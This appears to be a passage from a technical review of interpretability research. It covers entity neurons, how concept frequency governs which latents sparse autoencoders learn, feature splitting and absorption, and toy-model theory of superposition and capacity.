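These neurons plausibly respond to whatever the first few layers have put together from the name. For a fixed phrase such as the FBI's full name, that may be the whole entity, and for "Atlético de Madrid" it may be mostly the last word. *Patchscopes* (2024), which describes a method for turning a model's internal representations into readable text, gives some support for this. In one of its examples, the representation at the end of an entity's name takes in more of the preceding words from layer to layer.

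The best way to separate an entity from its name is to use one name for several entities. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the overall representations of five models cluster mentions of the same entity together when the wording differs, and keep mentions of different entities apart. The scores, which resemble precision and recall, ranged from 0.66 to 0.9. The information about entities was concentrated in a small number of dimensions in the early layers. Models therefore tell entities apart early on, but they can do so with a few shared directions, without a neuron for each entity.

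The equivalent test for a single neuron would compare how it behaves for Barack Obama and Michelle Obama, or for Paris in France and Paris in Texas. Shone and Dunlap found that one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both for the Gospel writer and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, so that neuron would probably fail the test.

### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the search on seven models. In the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, 123 neurons passed the ablation test. This shows that the neurons survive further training, but not that a model trained from scratch would develop them again. Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family, is a better test of whether they would reappear. Its candidates were also mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities both passed the ablation test and had questions the model could answer with the real name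 in place. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in this model, so the researchers illustrated the effect with London and Paris.

The remaining four models come from other developers. In the table below, an entity passes the injection test if injecting up to five neurons brings the answer's probability to at least 30% of its level with the real name, and clearly above the controls.

| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Also passed injection | Share passing both |
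|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Even in OLMo, the best of the four, reversing a neuron also reduced recall about the control entity. Across the four models, other forms of a name led to the same top neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why these models differ from Qwen. The four models may also spread each entity over more neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

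The closest independent test from later in 2026 was also discouraging. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined 17 models from five developers, though not Qwen2.5-7B. They found the neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris or Einstein and held such a neuron at a fixed activation. The output got worse and did not turn towards the concept. Adding a direction that spans many neurons did steer the output. For example, a Paris direction moved a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower.

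Wu and colleagues also found that a neuron looks more selective on the sentences used to choose it than on new sentences. In one representative model, the gap between a neuron's activations with and without its concept was about six standard deviations on the first set and about two on the second. For several concepts, the gap on new sentences was smaller than the gap for pseudo-concepts, which the researchers used to estimate the effect of chance.

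The two studies are compatible. Yona and colleagues tested their neurons on questions that differed from the prompts used to find them, which guards against part of this problem. They also injected each neuron into a representation that already stood for a generic entity. A neuron may be able to select Obama from the entities a model knows but not to introduce Obama into a text about something else.

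### What the study shows about popularity

In the abstract of the entity-cell paper, Yona and colleagues state that coverage is higher for popular entities, but their 200 entities can't show this because all of them are popular. They chose countries, cities and widely known people first, then filled the remaining places in order of popularity. They report no comparison group of obscure entities and no counts of how often each name appears in Qwen's training data, so the study can't show how often a name must appear before a model develops a neuron for it, or whether such a threshold exists. A model may also handle obscure names differently, since Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that signal whether a model recognises an entity.

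Within the list, an entity's fame is a poor predictor of whether its neuron passed the ablation test. The neurons for George Washington, Italy and China failed, while those for Nebraska, Mali and the wrestler Chris Jericho passed. A failure doesn't show that the model has no neuron for the entity. The model might have several neurons for a very common entity, so the others could still support recall when the top-ranked one is reversed.

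People passed less often than places, at 26 of 48 (54%) against 56 of 82 (68%). If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The number of words in the name may matter more. Of the 79 people and places with one-word names, 56 passed (71%), compared with 26 of the 51 with longer names (51%). One-word people did about as well as one-word places, at 69% and 71%, although there were only 16 such people. This comparison divides the list after the fact, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence that some of these neurons respond mainly to the last word of a name. Unlike "Stockholm", "Washington" is ambiguous on its own, since it could refer to a president, a state or a capital city.

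## How well does frequency predict which concepts a sparse autoencoder finds?

How often a concept appears in text predicts fairly well whether a sparse autoencoder has a latent for it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had about an even chance of having a latent if it made up roughly one token in *N*, where *N* is the number of latents that ever activate. But Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoders on nearly the same mix of text as Sonnet, so a concept that is rare in one training set is rare in the other, and its rarity in either could explain why it has no latent.

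### The completeness study

Templeton and colleagues looked for a concept in a dictionary by giving Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recording the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some part of it. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists would not count for Feynman unless it added a phrase such as "especially Richard Feynman", which would be just enough.

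The 60% figure for the London boroughs comes from this test, which investigated why some concepts have latents and others don't. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked concepts that vary widely in frequency and that a single, fairly unambiguous word can express. They estimated each frequency by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data for the word with a space on either side. This count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" along with the metal and misses any mention followed by a comma.

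Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely did not. In all four categories, the chance of a latent rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent was always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, meaning those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

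| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Even chance of a latent at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the three curves roughly overlap. Whether the autoencoder finds a concept therefore depends on how common the concept is relative to the number of alive latents.

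The threshold is approximate because it depends on how the researchers counted dead latents. A latent that fired only for a concept seen once in 12 million tokens would have about a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens. Some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may therefore represent very rare concepts.

Templeton and colleagues use the threshold to estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times as many as in their largest dictionary. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total would be nearly 3 billion.

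Better training can avoid most of that waste. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% of them died. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million had.

The amount of text may be a harder limit. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens, in which a once-in-a-billion concept would appear about 40 times. If an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the text needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, where an SAE with ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens before training levelled off. They note that the slower growth can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that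 help to train each latent would shrink towards zero.

### Why the most frequent concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the pattern by treating an SAE's latents as a limited supply that training divides among the model's features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles. Neither assumption is strictly true, since superposition means that directions overlap. But together they allow the SAE's average loss to split into a separate term for each feature:

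average loss = Σᵢ *pᵢ* *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*), with Σᵢ *nᵢ* = *N*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of inputs that contain feature *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of latents assigned to it, and *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) is the loss on that feature when it is present. *N* is the total number of latents. Training should divide the latents among the features in the way that makes the sum smallest.

The simplest features are discrete, meaning they are either present at a fixed strength or absent. If a discrete feature has no latent, the SAE fails to reconstruct it and incurs a loss of 1 each time it appears. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and the loss falls to the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. The first latent for feature *i* therefore reduces the expected loss by *pᵢ*(1 − λ), where *pᵢ* is the probability that the feature appears. Further latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss, so an SAE with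 *N* latents minimizes its loss by assigning one to each of the *N* most frequent features.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and three features appear in 100, 40 and 10 of every 10,000 inputs. If two latents represent the two most common features, the total loss over those inputs is 10 + 4 + 10 = 24. Moving the second latent to the rarest feature raises the total to 10 + 40 + 1 = 51.

The same reasoning can explain why the three curves in the completeness study overlap. Under Zipf's law, a pattern common in word counts, the frequency of the *n*th most common item is proportional to 1/*n*. The frequency of the rarest concept with a latent would then be inversely proportional to the dictionary's size, so doubling the dictionary would halve that frequency. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about a link with Zipf's law.

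The derivation also predicts a sharp cut-off, with a latent for every concept above the frequency threshold and none below it, but the measured curves rise gradually. Errors in the word counts would blur a sharp cut-off, as would anything besides frequency that affects which concepts get latents.

### When one feature takes millions of latents

Some features need more than one dimension. A model might represent the time of year as a position on a circle, with December next to January. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, with each latent covering a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore reduce its loss more by adding another latent for a common circular feature than by adding a first latent for a rare concept.

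To see how far this could go, they assumed that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that *n* latents reduce the loss on any feature to *n*^−β. A small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. In the best division, moving one latent from any feature to another gains nothing, which requires

*nᵢ* ∝ *pᵢ*^(1/(1+β)) ∝ *i*^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

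The SAE finds features down to the point where *nᵢ* falls to about 1. If β is larger than α, the number of features it finds, *D*(*N*), grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and

*D*(*N*) ∝ *N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. A single multidimensional feature can be enough to cause this shortfall. In one simulation, the most common feature had several dimensions and all the others were discrete. With α at 0.5 and β far below it, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million or so latents all went to the most common feature.

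Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. Their best evidence against it comes from toy features that vary in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic. The SAEs trained on these features stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They also looked for crowded features in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. Latents that share a feature should point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in Gemma Scope did.

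The value of α is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the Gemma Scope latents by how often they fire, found that frequency falls with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and took this to mean an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative. β, which is positive, would then be larger than α, and the problem would not arise. They also suggest a range of 0.07 to 0.34 for α, based on how language models improve with size, but call this highly speculative.

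The completeness study also leaves open whether a few common features absorb most of the latents. If they do, the formulas imply that the frequency threshold falls in proportion to *N*^−(1+β). With β at 0.05, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for some of their toy features, going from 1 million to 12 million alive latents would lower the threshold about 14-fold. The one-over-*N* rule predicts 12-fold, and the difference would be hard to detect in curves based on rough word counts. A dictionary could therefore appear to follow the rule even if a few features absorbed most of its latents.

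### How close real dictionaries come to the ideal

Michaud and colleagues' theory describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on data with 3,200 known directions. Each SAE also had 3,200 latents, so the best dictionary would have had one latent for each direction. All four designs recovered far fewer directions than that, and almost all of the ones they recovered were among the most frequent, as the theory predicts.

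Recovery depended on the autoencoder's design as well as on frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 directions equally common, TopK, the design that had done best, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The other three designs still recovered almost none, even though they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 directions.

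Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 known features, some of which tend to occur together. None of the SAE designs they tried was perfect, and the one whose latents best matched the true features was comparatively poor at reconstructing the data. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better match to the features, which weakens any argument about a dictionary's contents based on the loss alone.

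Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more general argument in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, without assuming that each latent serves one feature. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few underlying features, that no two features always occur together, and that the SAE uses the right number of latents per input. They then prove that any SAE with a loss close enough to the minimum has a latent for every sufficiently common feature. For a dictionary of *m* latents, a feature is sufficiently common if its frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all features after the *m*th most common.

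This guarantee is much weaker than one latent for each of the *m* most frequent features. For example, if frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, the number of features it covers grows only in proportion to √*m*. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. For each model, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted, meaning they had a close match in every larger dictionary. Persistent latents tended to be more frequent. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

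The completeness study by Templeton and colleagues started with concepts and looked for matching latents. Peng and colleagues instead measured how often latents fired. Their result supports the idea that SAEs find common features first, but it can't show how common a particular city or person must be to get a latent.

### How splitting and absorption distort the count

A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary can have several in a larger one, each covering part of it, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A latent for mathematics can likewise split into separate latents for algebra and geometry.

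Absorption leaves gaps in what a general latent fires on. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may fail to fire on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead. Someone reading the general latent's activations might conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

Absorption could mislead a search for people in the same way. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for Margaret Thatcher. If the dictionary also had a latent for British prime ministers, that latent might fire for all of them except Thatcher, even though the model represents her as a prime minister.

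Jin and colleagues prove that the usual sparsity penalties encourage both effects. Suppose an activation contains a general feature with strength 3 and a more specific one with strength 4, at right angles to each other. Separate latents for the two features have a total activity of 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent that points along the sum of the features reconstructs the same activation with an activity of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The penalty is therefore smaller if the SAE merges the general feature into the specific latent. TopK designs encourage merging in a similar way, since it frees one of the limited number of latents that can be active at once.

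However, splitting may be temporary as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect words beginning with "a". In their dictionary of 512 latents, the best one fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the best one fired on only 24%, because more specific latents, such as one for "ab", fired instead. At 131,072 latents, the best one fired on 95%, even though the dictionary also had a separate latent for "ab".

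Their explanation is that a small dictionary has room for only one latent for the whole family, a medium-sized one has room for a latent for each combination of general and specific features, and a large one can represent every feature separately. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per text as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on the number of active latents, and their theory implies that Anthropic's SAEs for Sonnet had this problem.

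In the completeness study, San Francisco would count as found whether it had one latent or eleven, because the human judges accepted a latent that covered only part of a concept. But the ten extra latents could have gone to rarer concepts. The simple rule assumes one latent per concept, so splitting should push the threshold above the frequency the rule predicts.

### Does the threshold describe Sonnet or its dictionary?

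Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether frequency matters in Sonnet's training data or in the SAE's. A rare element might lack a latent because it appeared too rarely in Sonnet's training data for Sonnet to form a feature for it. Or Sonnet might have the feature, but the element appeared too rarely in the SAE's training data for the SAE to find it. The London boroughs can't distinguish these explanations, because Sonnet may contain information about some of them without having dedicated features for them.

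Keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text can separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an informal experiment that did this on Sonnet. The 34-million dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. The closest were broader, covering resources for making dangerous or illegal items such as bombs and drugs. When the researchers added synthetic text on biological weapons to the SAE's training data, latents for narrower topics appeared, including one for the modification of pathogens. Sonnet had not changed, so its activations must have contained information that the first dictionary missed. The researchers give no counts and call the result preliminary.

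Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran a more controlled comparison on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs with identical settings and 32,768 latents each, one on web text and one on conversations with chatbots. They tested how well each could rebuild the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single latent from the conversation SAE matched this direction about as well as 32 latents from the web-text SAE. They suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text to be worth a latent.

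The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chatbot training. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. In this case, the SAE's training data mattered more than whether the model had been trained as a chatbot. The result may not carry over to entities, because refusal is a behaviour rather than a person or place, and the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and data.

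Other researchers have used the same dependence on frequency to find rare concepts without enlarging the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a small sample of physics papers, collected similar passages from a large body of web text, and used them to continue training an existing SAE with 16,384 latents. The resulting SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on the full web text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size and had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis.

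Specialising an SAE in one kind of text makes it worse at reconstructing other kinds, because the number of latents stays the same. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the SAE trained on conversations explained 81% of the variance on conversations and 74% on web text. The SAE trained on web text explained 75% on conversations and 81% on web text.

In the widest comparison, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model using five collections of text, some of them overlapping. Any two of the resulting dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The shared latents tended to be frequent in both collections, as the theory predicts. The mismatches are not all due to the text, though, since SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025)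 reports one such comparison, in which only 30% of latents were shared.

These experiments show that a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data strongly affects which latents the SAE learns. They do not rule out an effect of the language model's training data, because none of them varied how often a concept appeared there while keeping the SAE's data fixed. Doing so would require training several language models, which takes far more compute than training several SAEs.

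An easier test would be to repeat the completeness study on a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs can produce interpretable latents even for such models. If a similar threshold appeared there, it would have to come from the text and the way SAEs divide up their latents, because the model would have learned nothing.

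## Why does training give some concepts a dimension of their own?

Frequency can give a concept an advantage in the model as well as in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but for a different reason. In toy networks simple enough to analyse fully, training gives a feature its own dimension when errors in representing it would raise the loss much more than errors in representing the features competing with it. Features that matter less share dimensions, and those that matter least may get none. Rare features are at a disadvantage because errors on them add to the loss less often. But rare features can also share a dimension with little interference, because they hardly ever occur together. A rare concept may therefore have a direction in the model that overlaps with others, even if the sparse autoencoder has no latent for it.

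### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then rebuild the original. Each number in the original list was a feature, usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Because the researchers defined the features themselves, they could see exactly what the network did with each one.

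The network gives feature *i* a direction *wᵢ* in a narrow layer, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. It multiplies each direction by its feature's value *xᵢ* and adds up the results to get a single point, *h*. To read a feature back, it measures *h* along the same direction, adds a constant *bᵢ*, and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called a ReLU:

*x̂ᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*)

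Training makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

Σᵢ *Iᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

The importance *Iᵢ* sets how much a mistake about feature *i* counts. In a language model, the equivalent would be how useful it is to recognise a concept when it occurs.

A feature has its own dimension if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and shares dimensions if its direction overlaps with some of them. If the vector representing a feature shrinks to zero, the network has dropped that feature.

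Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the two most important ones got a dimension each and the network dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

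The same network without the ReLU never keeps more features than it has dimensions. If two features have overlapping directions, each changes the value read for the other whenever it occurs, even when the other is absent. When the two directions are opposite, though, this change is always negative, and the ReLU removes it.

### What sharing costs

When A and B share one number, as in the earlier example, the reading is wrong only when both occur and cancel out. If each occurs independently with probability *p*, this happens on a fraction *p*² of inputs. If the network drops B instead, it is wrong about B whenever B occurs, which is a fraction *p* of inputs.

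Dropping feature B therefore adds 1/*p* times as much loss on B as sharing does. This ratio is 10 at *p* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *p* = 0.001. Sharing also causes mistakes about A, which dropping B would avoid. Shi and colleagues count mistakes about both features, which halves the ratios to 5 and 500 and makes sharing the better choice whenever *p* is below one half.

Suppose A occurs with probability *p*₁ and B with probability *p*₂. Dropping B gives an expected loss of *p*₂, and having A and B share a dimension gives 2*p*₁*p*₂, so sharing is better if *p*₁ is below one half, however rare B is. The same threshold applies whether B occurs once in a thousand tokens or once in a billion, because rarity reduces both losses by the same factor. The threshold does depend on importance: if a mistake about A adds 99 times as much loss as a mistake about B, sharing is better only if A occurs on fewer than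 1% of inputs.

Rarity counts against a feature once the network has used both ends of every dimension. A layer with *m* dimensions has room for only 2*m* features this way. If it holds more, some directions must point partly the same way. Each time a common feature occurs, the network then also gets a faint false reading of its neighbours, which the ReLU can't remove because it is positive. A negative constant *bᵢ* can cancel small false readings, but it weakens the true ones too. The harm from keeping a rare feature now depends on how often its neighbours occur, while the benefit still depends on how often the feature itself occurs.

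Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five equally important features in a plane, each present on 5% of inputs. The best arrangement was a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the others moved into its space. When it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best network dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. A feature close to the threshold could therefore survive in one network and disappear from another trained in the same way.

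### Measuring a share of a dimension

Capacity measures how much of a dimension each feature has:

*Cᵢ* = |*wᵢ*|⁴ / Σⱼ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*)²

The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. If no other direction overlaps with *wᵢ*, the numerator and denominator are equal and the capacity is 1. Each overlap adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0.

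If three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, the dot product of any two is −½. The denominator is then 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1½, so each feature has a capacity of ⅔. If one feature instead has an axis to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis, the first has a capacity of 1 and the others have 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each. The total capacity in both cases is 2, the number of dimensions in a plane.

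| Arrangement in a plane | Features kept | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes, one feature on each | 2 | 1 |
| One feature on its own axis, two opposite on the other | 3 | 1, ½ and ½ |
| Three directions at 120 degrees | 3 | ⅔ |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | ⅖ |

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the total capacity a network gives its features cannot exceed its number of dimensions. Trained networks usually come close to this limit, at least in toy models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports 3,200 training runs in which the networks used nearly all of their capacity.

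A network can still represent a feature that has a low capacity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a network to put 160 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature absent from 99% of inputs. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, which was below the 0.1 level under which the study had said a feature might not be represented. But the network rebuilt the features with a low error, and their directions were longer on average than that of a feature with its own dimension. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others. The capacities added up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions, so this network was an exception to the pattern in *Spectral Superposition*.

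Capacity also doesn't measure which combinations of features the network can tell apart. Shi and colleagues point out that three features 120 degrees apart can be read perfectly when only one is present, but when all three are present at equal strength they cancel out, leaving the layer in the same state as if none were present.

### How training divides the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues model training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. In the best division, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, since otherwise moving some capacity from one to another would reduce the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that shared level when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit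 is below that level even at zero capacity.

It makes sense for features to share a dimension only if each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more, it is better to give one feature a full dimension before giving the next any capacity, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

To find out when returns diminish, the researchers solved a toy model with a different task. The network must compute Σᵢ *vᵢxᵢ*², a weighted sum of squared features, using fewer neurons than there are features. Here *vᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. Whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis *k*, which for a feature centred on zero is the average of *x*⁴ divided by the square of the average of *x*². Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. Features can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above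 3, the value for a normal distribution; otherwise each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

The kurtosis threshold of 3 is easy to pass. A feature that is present with probability *p*, with values uniformly distributed around zero when present, has a kurtosis of 9/(5*p*). This is above 3 whenever the feature is present on fewer than 60% of inputs, as any named person or place would be.

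Above the threshold, the best capacity for a feature is

*Cᵢ* = ((*k* − 1)*vᵢ*/*t* − 2) / (*k* − 3)

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. Here *t* is the importance at which a feature earns a whole dimension, and it settles at the level where all the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Features get nothing if their importance is below 2*t*/(*k* − 1). When features are present on 10% of inputs, *k* is 18, and a feature keeps some capacity unless it is more than 8.5 times less important than *t*. At 0.1% of inputs, *k* is 1,800 and the margin grows to about 900 times.

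The same model shows roughly how important a concept must be to get its own dimension. Suppose one of *N* features is more important than the rest, which are all equally important. In a layer with *D* dimensions, that feature is sure to get its own dimension if it is at least (*N* − 1)/(*D* − 1) times as important as each of the others. With 100,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is about 100 times, or roughly the combined importance of the features that could otherwise have shared the dimension. This would explain why so few people have a dedicated feature, although nobody has measured how important, say, Trump or Pence is to CLIP.

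In the original toy model, however, important features get their own dimensions less readily. When Scherlis and colleagues trained it with six features in three dimensions, features continued to share dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This may be because sharing does little harm when features are rare. If feature A occurs on one input in 1,000, putting feature B at the opposite end of A's dimension is better than dropping B until A is about 1,000 times as important as B. Whether an important concept gets its own dimension therefore depends on the network's design and task as well as on the concept.

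The kurtosis result is also limited evidence about individual rare concepts. All the features in that model are equally rare, and the researchers scaled them to have the same variance, so rarer features are also stronger when they occur. A real concept's frequency would affect both its kurtosis and its importance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which applies the idea of capacity to trained networks, defines importance as a feature's value for reducing the loss and lists frequency, predictiveness and relevance to the task among its determinants.

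A concept can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. The narrow layer of the original toy model has no activation function, so rotating all its directions together would not change the loss. Elhage and colleagues argue that training favors lining features up with neurons only where a network applies a function to each neuron separately, and even then they often don't line up. The theory can explain why a concept might get a direction at right angles to the rest, but explaining a dedicated neuron also requires a reason for that direction to line up with a neuron.

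### When a few features are common and most are rare

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the toy model on features whose frequencies follow a power law, in which the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^*s*. Zipf's law is the case where *s* is 1. They used up to 10,240 features and varied the number of dimensions, *m*.

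Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of sharing with weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks a network's weights a little at each step. With enough weight decay, the network kept only about *m* features, mostly the most frequent ones, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the weight decay, so that it pushed every direction towards a length of 1, the network kept all the features, which they call strong superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalises their theory and traces the shift from partial to full representation.

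Under weak superposition, a rare concept is not represented at all, and the loss depends on the total frequency of all the missing features. Under strong superposition, it has a direction, but that direction overlaps with those of other features. In a layer with *m* dimensions, up to about *m*²/2 of the most frequent features spread out almost as evenly as geometry allows, with a typical overlap of 1/√*m*. With 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 8 million directions with typical overlaps of 1/64. The remaining, rarer features have larger overlaps. Liu and colleagues suggest that these features mainly overlap with one another, which would limit the loss because two rare features seldom occur together.

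Under strong superposition, the typical squared overlap is 1/*m*, so the loss from interference should fall in proportion to 1/*m* as a model gets wider. The toy networks did this unless the feature frequencies fell off very steeply, with *s* above about 1.5. Under weak superposition, the loss followed a power law in *m* only when the feature frequencies also followed a power law, and it usually fell more slowly than 1/*m*.

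Liu and colleagues then studied four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. Every token had a direction of substantial length, even though tokens far outnumbered dimensions. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* increased. The researchers fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m* raised to a power, and the best-fitting power was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore reduce that term by about 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts.

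The match is good, but it is weak evidence about rare people and places. The output layer has a direction for every token by design, but a token is not a concept, and most rare names consist of several tokens, so they have no direction of their own there. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may keep even unimportant tokens in that layer because the model has to avoid predicting them at the wrong time. This reason may not apply to concepts in the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. The exponent could also have other causes, since wider models tend to be deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement must come from the layers that process the text. How much real networks rely on superposition is still disputed.

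### A missing latent is not a missing concept

If language models are in strong superposition, they can hold many concepts that a dictionary misses. A dictionary can run out of latents, but a layer with *m* dimensions can hold more than *m* concepts by letting their directions overlap a little more. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures how many channels a network would need to carry its features without any interference. In its example, a network with 1,000 features needs only 50 channels because most of the features are rarely active.

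The model is also trained on far more examples of a rare concept than the SAE is. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the training data of the SAE for GPT-4, but 10,000 times in the training data of a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's experiment on the topic of biological weapons fits this account, since more specific latents appeared without any change to Sonnet.

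Still, the theory only says that a rare concept may have a direction. The toy networks of Liu and colleagues kept every feature when the training procedure pushed all directions towards a length of 1, however little each feature contributed, so they can't show that ordinary training would do the same. In the pentagon experiment, a feature disappeared when it was only 2.5 times rarer than its neighbours, although a plane has much less room than a layer with thousands of dimensions. There is also no reason for training to give capacity to a concept that doesn't help the model predict anything, however often the concept appears.

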